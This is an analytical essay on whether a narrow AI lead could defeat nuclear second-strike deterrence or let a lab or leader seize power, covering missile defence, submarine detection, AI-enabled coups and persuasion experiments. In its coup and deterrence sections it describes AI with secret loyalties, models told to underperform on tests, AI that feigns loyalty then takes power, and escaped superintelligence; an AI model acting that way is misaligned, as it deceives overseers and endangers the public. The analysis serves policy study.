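A state with nuclear missiles can resist a country that is far richer and more advanced. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the output of North Korea. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the issues it cares about most. The gap with North Korea is about ten times the 100-fold gap in Sytsma's simulations, so nuclear weapons are an obstacle to dominance through economic growth as well as through a narrow lead in AI.

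Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, protects nuclear-armed states. The United States keeps its weapons in hardened silos, on submarines and on bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places, while Britain relies on submarines alone. To disarm such a state, the country leading in AI would have to destroy nearly all of its weapons before launch, block the order to launch them or shoot down the missiles in flight.

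### How many warheads would get through

Suppose the leader attacks first and its rival still has 100 warheads to fire back. If the leader's defences stop each warhead independently with a probability of 0.95, an average of five will get through, and with a probability of 0.99, an average of one will.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
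| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

In practice, failures would probably come in groups. A defence that worked perfectly 19 times out of 20 and failed completely the other time would also let through five warheads on average, but its owner would face a 5 per cent chance of being hit by all 100. Weapons also survive in groups, because one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines would sink all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

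The leader would also have to trust these probabilities without a full test. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe the claim, and then whether to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on it.

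Strategists disagree about how many of a rival's warheads new weapons would have to stop. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would change little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leading country that could limit the damage might make more credible threats, even if it never wanted to fight.

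The answer also depends on what the attacker values. A reader of the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI system acting for itself might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side, because it could restore itself from backups. The author agreed that such an attacker would need a smaller lead than a government that wants to protect its citizens.

### Finding submarines

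Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for disturbances.

*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, considers a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines and use them until late in this century. Before the last of them first went to sea, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the time the class retired. One possible source of such progress is a superconductor that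 works at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. Researchers were using AI to look for one but had not confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February.

The tenfold speed-up is an illustrative assumption. It is far above METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, and improving a model, unlike developing the sensors, requires no ships or sea trials. Even if research did move that fast, somebody would still have to build the sensors and put them in the water.

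Underwater drones could carry sensors to find submarines. If each drone could watch 100 square miles (an invented figure), covering 10 million square miles of ocean would take 100,000 drones, plus spares for those recharging or broken. Most current drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves. A leader might need fewer drones if they waited in narrow straits and followed each submarine that passed. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of drones in this way against American submarines.

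Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were relatively noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

A rival can respond by jamming sensors, playing submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its submarines near home, where its forces can protect them. AI also helps the side that is hiding, for instance by controlling drones that imitate a submarine. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another twenty years.

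### Finding missiles on trucks

AI may make more difference on land. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and public photographs of launchers on parade could help train AI to recognise them. Better software would reduce the area an attacker had to search, so it would need fewer warheads to destroy everything there. The rival could see a new network of ocean sensors, but it might not notice a sudden improvement in how the leader processed its existing intelligence.

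The rival can respond with simple measures that need no advanced AI, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving its launchers faster. In a crisis it could also attack the leader's satellites. Decoys work because an attacker may have to hit all of them. If the leader's software identified all 100 of the rival's launchers but also mistook 900 decoys for real ones, the leader would have to attack 1,000 vehicles at nearly the same moment. Both sides in Ukraine already use decoys that imitate the appearance, heat and radar signature of real equipment.

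### Shooting down the survivors

A leader with missile defence could fail to destroy some of its rival's weapons and still survive. A missile launched from Russia or China takes less than half an hour to reach the United States and can release decoys along with its warheads. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

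Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the main obstacle is cost, and that AI could remove it by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can outbuild the defence. But if AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a rival without comparable AI still pays $1 million for a missile, the defence has the advantage. The country leading in AI could also build satellites and underwater drones more cheaply, and more accurate missiles might let it use smaller warheads that would kill far fewer people.

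The size of the saving is uncertain. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to estimate how much of their spending AI might replace. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent, administration and sales for 21 or 22 per cent, and production for the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. Even if everything except production became free, a tenfold reduction in total cost would require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks this is possible because many components cost far more than the materials in them. A sensor that measures which way a satellite is pointing can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

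Comparing one interceptor with one missile is too favourable to the defence when the interceptors orbit the Earth, because most of them are in the wrong place at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile soon after launch. Even at Pimpale's price of $100,000 each, that many would cost $160 million, or 160 times his price for a missile. The same interceptors could deal with launches from other places or at other times, but a rival could fire many missiles together from one area. Faster interceptors would reduce the number needed, while missiles that finished their powered flight sooner would increase it.

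Building the system would also give the rival time to make more warheads or find other ways to deliver them. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that no missile shield would stop. The Trump administration has estimated that its Golden Dome missile defence programme will take three years, an estimate the essay calls generous.

### Stopping the order to launch

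The leader in AI might instead try to stop its rival's government from ordering retaliation. AI could look for flaws in the networks that warn of an attack and carry orders to the missiles. This approach would require much less manufacturing than missile defence, and recent cyber tests make it more plausible than it was a few years ago.

But these networks have many backups. The American network includes more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. A government that found an intruder in any of these systems might also conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

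States have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter to pass on authority to retaliate if its leaders could no longer communicate, and Russia reportedly still has it. A cyberattack on command networks therefore seems more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. A delay of a few hours could still matter if the state leading in AI used it to find the remaining missiles.

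### Avoiding a nuclear confrontation

A leader might instead seek what Hendrycks and his co-authors call "subnuclear dominance", which leaves the rival's nuclear weapons intact. It might demand small concessions one at a time, none worth a nuclear war, and use hidden sabotage to slow the rival's economy. Extremely persuasive AI might help it convince the rival's leaders that resistance was pointless.

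Pressuring a nuclear-armed rival is dangerous because nobody knows in advance which demand will be too much. A government might tolerate years of pressure and then react violently to something minor. The rival could also use its own AI systems to check information from the AI leader's systems. If the pressure depended on overwhelming conventional forces, the AI leader would have to build them first.

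### What would have to be built

Only two methods require little new production: using software to find missile launchers in existing intelligence, and attacking command networks. A state could develop both without noticeably changing its GDP, and perhaps without its rivals noticing. But neither would find submarines at sea, and the state would need an existing arsenal to destroy the launchers its software found. Even the United States, which has such an arsenal, would face retaliation from any submarine it missed.

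The other methods require very large numbers of satellites, interceptors or drones but, like the atomic bomb, they might take only a small share of a large economy's output. A programme costing $3.5 trillion over twenty years would take about 0.5 per cent of American GDP a year, slightly more than the Manhattan Project took at its peak. A shield against Russia would cost far more, but the United States might be able to afford one if costs fell tenfold.

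A state that already has a very large economy might therefore overturn the nuclear balance before its growth accelerates. This is a weaker claim than saying a laboratory could do it with software alone. In that case, rivals would have better warning signs than GDP, since they can count satellites and watch factories being built.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI to improve its defences and factories. It argues that Russia and the smaller nuclear powers would eventually be much more vulnerable, partly because richer countries would outgrow them until they became dependent or collapsed, as the Soviet Union did. In those cases, then, the leader would win partly through economic growth.

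### Whether rivals would have time to respond

A temporary advantage could be enough if the leader were ready to use it before its rival adapted. The outcome depends on how quickly AI progress produces usable weapons and how quickly the threatened state can change its forces. Pruet and colleagues write that AI's abilities might rise gradually as developers spend more on it, jump abruptly, or become extraordinary in a few areas while remaining ordinary in others.

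A rival has the most time to respond when progress is gradual and could have almost none when it is abrupt. Even a small improvement in AI can sometimes have a sudden effect. Suppose a military plan contains a trap that an opponent can detect only by looking eight moves ahead. An AI system that looks seven moves ahead is no better at avoiding the trap than one that looks three ahead, but a system that looks eight ahead avoids it completely.

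Uneven progress most closely matches the idea of a narrow lead, and it is poorly suited to disarming a major nuclear power. An AI system that was very good at finding missile trucks would still leave submarines and silos untouched. One that was very good at finding submarines would be more dangerous to Britain, which carries all its nuclear weapons on them. But Pruet and colleagues find that the best models have so far tended to improve at many things together, so the first developer to reach one important threshold may reach several.

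The leader's own armed forces could also slow it down. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, has said that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. In a report for RAND, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) also suggest that American forces may have to change important parts of how they operate before they can exploit AI. Absorbing AI well enough to carry out a disarming strike would be especially hard, because thousands of steps would have to work the first time.

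The threatened state may also be slow to adapt. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They doubt that upgrades to existing weapons could keep pace if science sped up greatly, and suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed. A rival could hang netting over its roads much sooner, but this would not protect its submarines.

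### The race before anyone is dominant

Governments may act on the possibility of dominance long before they know whether it is real. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate committee that human-level AI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). Even a reasonable warning like this can make the situation more dangerous, because other governments hear it too.

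*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that must each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Invented numbers can illustrate the dilemma. Finishing first is worth 10 points and finishing second 2. Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to finish first, while one that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance. A country that accelerates loses 2 points because of the added risk.

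| | Rival keeps the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the normal pace | 6 | 3.6 |
| Accelerate | 6.4 | 4 |

Each country scores higher by accelerating, whatever its rival does. So both accelerate and get 4 points each, although they would have got 6 each if neither had. If both believed that being first was worth only 8 points, neither would gain by accelerating. The race in this example depends entirely on what the two governments expect, and they could be wrong.

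*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought human-level AI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing normal government procedures. A nuclear state that feared for its deterrent might build more warheads, plan to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. These steps would make a disarming strike harder but would also increase the risk of an accidental war.

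### Sabotage

A rival could also try to stop the leader's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think that such sabotage is relatively easy and that the threat of it therefore already restrains the leading states.

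A rival may have reason to do this even if it trusts the leader's intentions. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that if an American superintelligence escaped control and took over, China would be no better off than under American domination.

The threat works only if rivals can tell when to carry it out. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute sees no equivalent way to detect when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A state may attack too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial data centre, or wait until the leader has already trained the system that the state feared. Copies of that system could then survive even if an attack destroyed the building where it was trained.

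Nuclear deterrence also protects the leader. If the United States can't safely attack Chinese missile silos, China can't safely bomb American data centres either. Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, but it may only delay a project. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) argues that preventive war is unlikely. It also argues that a state is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop someone else from gaining one, which would mean the attacker could be the leader.

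*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes reducing the danger by making American AI harder to disrupt and preparing to counter new weapons, instead of trying to win the race. This conflicts with MAIM, because rivals can't stop a project that can survive sabotage. The strategy would be most reassuring if both sides could survive whatever the other developed first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of attack.

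### How a leader might reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could persuade other nuclear powers that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They propose this reassurance for America's benefit, since a frightened rival might start a war that both countries would regret.

A country's promises may count for little once it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, because it would have less to fear from breaking them and its government or aims might have changed. Spending a lot of money to prove good intentions would not help much either. An aggressive government planning to exploit its lead has even more reason than a peaceful one to prevent an early attack, so it would be willing to spend just as much.

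A better method would make aggression harder or less worthwhile. The United States could give others valuable assets to hold, which it would lose if it broke its commitment, but the assets would have to be worth more than what it could gain by dominating its rivals. It could also build AI systems that refused to help violate another country's sovereignty. But a developer with access to a model's weights can often remove such refusals cheaply, and rivals would have to be sure that the United States had no secret data centre running a system without them. Even an AI system that had never worked on weapons could make discoveries that others later used in them.

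Patell and Guest suggest combining several imperfect measures, including regular diplomacy and published rules for how AI systems should behave. These measures don't have to remove all doubt. A rival will probably be unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States is close to achieving it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose the rival gives the first a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each of the others a 50 per cent chance if those before it are true. It then faces a 12.5 per cent chance of losing its independence, by its own estimate. If it thinks a preventive war would be a fifth as bad as that loss, it will attack only when the chance exceeds 20 per cent, so it has no reason to attack yet.

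If a breakthrough then convinced the rival that dominance was possible and close, the danger would rise to 50 per cent. To prevent an attack, the United States would have to persuade the rival that the chance of American aggression was below 20 per cent, just when American promises would be hardest to enforce. The rival might still wait if it expected to catch up soon, because the promises would have to last only until it did.

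## From a research lead inside a laboratory to political and military power

A laboratory, unlike a great power, has no armed forces that better AI could strengthen. Suppose a company, or a closed project inside a government, has AI far better than any yet released. To gain power over others, it would have to keep its lead, turn the AI's work into something useful outside the laboratory, take command of physical force and survive the response. At each step it would depend on people who could refuse to help.

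| Step | What a company needs from others | What a head of state needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lead | Silence from staff, and chips and electricity from suppliers | Silence from officials and contractors |
| Using it outside the laboratory | Customers, factories, an audience, or officials who install its systems | Civil servants who carry out the plans |
| Commanding force | Soldiers who would obey it, or weapons of its own | Soldiers who would obey an illegal order |
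| Surviving the response | Courts, workers and other armed units that do not resist | The same |

### Where other people can refuse

A plan to seize power with an unusually good model is harder to keep secret than the model itself, because hundreds of employees may know about the model and see nothing wrong with it. If each person who knows of the plan has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the plan has an 82 per cent chance of staying secret with 20 people, 13 per cent with 200, and almost none with 2,000. Automated research helps the plotters because a laboratory that no longer needs human researchers has fewer people who could expose them.

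The laboratory could use its AI to gain money, designs, influence or access. Earning a fortune by selling the AI means letting customers use it, and they can copy some of its abilities. A new weapon design is of little use until a factory builds the weapon, and influence requires an audience. The laboratory would gain access if, for instance, an army installed the laboratory's software in its planning system. That could matter more than the other three while adding only a few million dollars to GDP, but officials have to agree to it.

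Two failed coups illustrate the last two steps. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin almost without a fight and the German government fled. Civil servants ignored the new rulers, millions of workers went on strike, and the coup failed in less than a week. Obedient robots could have stormed the parliament in Moscow, but would have been less useful in Berlin, where the plotters had enough soldiers and still couldn't run the ministries, the trains or the power stations.

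### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study this dependence on other people in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have them because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too, but AI soldiers might be loyal to one person.

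For someone planning a coup, replacing people who might refuse matters more than raising output. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Suppose 5,000 robots could do the same job as those battalions. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1 billion, about 0.003 per cent of American GDP. If they replaced soldiers who cost as much, GDP would hardly change, but the plotters would no longer have to persuade 5,000 people to break the law.

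Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for AI that openly answers to one leader. A president might argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how the robots should respond to illegal orders. This could happen without a conspiracy, since the president has a legitimate claim to give most orders.

A secret loyalty is harder to create. A chief executive might tell a laboratory's AI researchers to train the next model to serve the executive while appearing to serve everyone. That model would help to train its successor in the same way, and an army might eventually buy weapons designed by a later model. Researchers have already built simple models with hidden aims. In 2025, doing this to a major model without colleagues noticing would still have been very difficult, but automated research would remove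 many of those colleagues. The loyalty could also be lost or discovered along the way. If each generation had a 90 per cent chance of passing it on intact and undetected, it would survive five generations about 59 per cent of the time.

The third danger is exclusive access, when only a few people can use the most capable AI. An executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, supposedly to work faster, and a head of state could do the same in the name of national security. Either could then use it to plan a political campaign, find gaps in the constitution or hack the army's robots. They might also hide its capabilities by telling it to do badly on tests.

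Most of the military routes in the Forethought report work only if the armed forces have already deployed many autonomous weapons. The exception is a secret arms build-up. In Forethought's illustration, a company automates its research, raises trillions of dollars, builds factories and robots, and makes a fleet of small drones to neutralise the government. The drones might be secret, but the trillions of dollars and the factories would show up in economic statistics long before the coup. A company on this route would gain power through growth, so it isn't an example of a narrow lead. Taking over forces that the state had already paid for would be much cheaper.

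Some routes to power require no robots. A coup often succeeds because officers expect it to and want to be on the winning side. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack the adviser so that it tells all these officers at the same time that the coup has broad support. This resembles Kokotajlo's account of conquest, except that the plotters would not need to win any battles first.

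Keeping power might require much more automation than seizing it. Forethought argues that a ruler with an AI workforce could ignore strikes and civil disobedience, and might stay in power indefinitely. But a few thousand robots cannot replace a country's electricians, nurses and lorry drivers, so a ruler who had automated only the army would still be vulnerable to strikes like those that defeated the rebels in Berlin. Robots might force some people back to work, but threats are a poor way to get skilled work from a whole population. By the time AI could do most of the population's jobs, economy-wide growth would probably be obvious.

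The ruler would also have to trust the AI. If the AI only seemed loyal, the coup might succeed, but the AI might later take power for itself.

To make such coups harder, Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help create hidden loyalties. It also recommends that independent auditors check for such loyalties, with full access to models and training data. It says armies should buy AI from several suppliers and divide control of it, so that no single person commands enough machines to stage a coup. It wants developers to share their best systems with oversight bodies and others, and governments to generally avoid putting all AI development into one project. A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but Forethought argues that even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts, because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity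 arose.

### Persuasion against human experts

Political influence is the part of this process with the best experimental evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

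| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with control | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned to practice for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The practice reduced the AI's advantage over them from 6.0 points to 4.1.

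The AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

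In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and talking to AI increased them by 21.3 pence. So AI can persuade people to act, at least when the action costs them a pound or less.

Most of the change in political opinions did not last. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A laboratory that wanted to shift opinion before an election would have to reach people shortly before they voted, or talk to them repeatedly.

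### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Some experiments pay voters to spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy, which doesn't happen in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an assistant that people use for other things quietly takes a side. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

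For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, but members of the third group each had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm opinions about it and it can come up in conversations about jobs and money.

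Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert campaign may have had no effect on that measure.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and never mentioned it to 40 per cent of the users it was supposed to persuade, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. They had made those changes because only a third of users encountered the subject in the first five weeks. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were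 no more persuaded. The covert group also rated its chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The comparison overstates how well the open conversation would work in a real campaign, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. If the 21 points faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg's follow-up, about 3 points would remain months later. The covert chatbot was also deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. But Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to be even less effective on a familiar and divisive issue.

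Small effects can still decide close elections. If 40 per cent of voters use one chatbot and it persuades 1 per cent of those users to switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 0.8 percentage points. But a president or governor elected this way could break any promise made to the company that runs the chatbot, and the company would still not command the army.

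The experiments suggest that AI is more useful for persuading people who willingly talk to it at length than for quietly influencing everyone. For a laboratory seeking power, those people might be a few hundred officials who rely on its AI for advice. Neither experiment tested this. The participants had little at stake, while an official may have colleagues, rival advisers and years of experience to draw on. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if all sides in a political contest depend on the same few models, power could go to the companies that decide which positions those models argue for.

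### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a leading AI company could set conditions on how its government used its technology. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

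Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary (now Secretary of War) Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also cover contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work.

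Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, saying the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the September ruling as a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon.

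It was a limited victory, because neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic could make the other give in. The Pentagon could end Anthropic's military business and make its own contractors choose other suppliers for defence work, but it didn't get to use Claude for any lawful purpose, as it had wanted. Anthropic could refuse its consent, go to court and keep selling to other customers. It kept its conditions but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying a rival's AI for the uses it had forbidden.

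This dispute also exposes a weakness in one of Forethought's proposed safeguards. Forethought recommends that AI companies use their contracts to restrict how governments use AI, and argues that a government cannot change those terms on its own. Hegseth's department could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could drop the company. Such a restriction protects the public only if every capable supplier insists on it or the law requires it.

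The government was also worried about the company's power over its models. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence Claude was itself a security risk. Forethought has the same worry about secret loyalties. An army that depends on a company's AI has to trust the company not to change how it behaves. The ruling let the government act on the possibility that a supplier might interfere, but it doesn't mean that Claude had a hidden loyalty.

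The case only partly shows what would happen if a laboratory had a very large lead, because Claude had close competitors in 2026 and the Pentagon could do without it. If Anthropic alone had AI that could find a rival country's missiles, the government would lose far more by excluding the company, but it would also have a much stronger reason to take control of the company. American police can reach Anthropic's staff, offices and many of its computers. The government had already shown that it would act quickly against a dangerous model when it put temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5. A large lead might therefore get a company better terms, but it could also end the company's independence.

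### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure, and focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to break the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence into capability and power. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish describes a diagram from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that contrasts the view that a more capable system more or less automatically becomes more powerful with the view that institutions and rules determine whether it does.

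In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore think it matters little whether AI can speed up AI research. Even a tenfold speed-up would not give a laboratory factories, security clearances or control of a police force.

The Pentagon dispute fits this view well, since Anthropic had one of the world's best models and still did not win an argument over a contract. Kokotajlo's own record also offers some support. The guide calls the technical predictions in his 2021 essay eerily accurate, but says his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. If AI's abilities are easier to predict than its effects on institutions, confident accounts of how a laboratory would gain power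 deserve less trust than forecasts of its models' abilities.

Hackenburg's results count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI clearly beat trained canvassers at getting people to give money away, but the stakes were far too low to settle the question. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's position more broadly, rejecting their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits.

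A stronger reply is that someone with AI can use the power of institutions that already exist. Clive took over an existing tax system in Bengal, and a president with an exceptionally good AI adviser would already have an army. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that much of what limits AI lies outside the technology, but those limits include generals, judges and civil servants, and a skilful AI adviser might help a leader persuade, appoint or replace them. They also argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives society time to respond. But a laboratory can deploy a model internally, to do its research or advise its chief executive, before outsiders know it exists.

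The owners of borrowed power can take it back. The Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems only three days after Hegseth's decision. To avoid this, a company would have to become too useful to remove, or gain control of the people who could remove it. A head of state already has that control, and may need AI mainly to keep it after breaking the law. A narrow lead is therefore more likely to bring power within a country to a leader who already governs it than to a company starting from nothing.

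If such a leader succeeded in the United States, they would gain control of the world's largest economy and a nuclear arsenal, neither of which the AI had to create. Russia and China would still have their missiles, and they might be even less willing to trust a government that had just overthrown its constitution.
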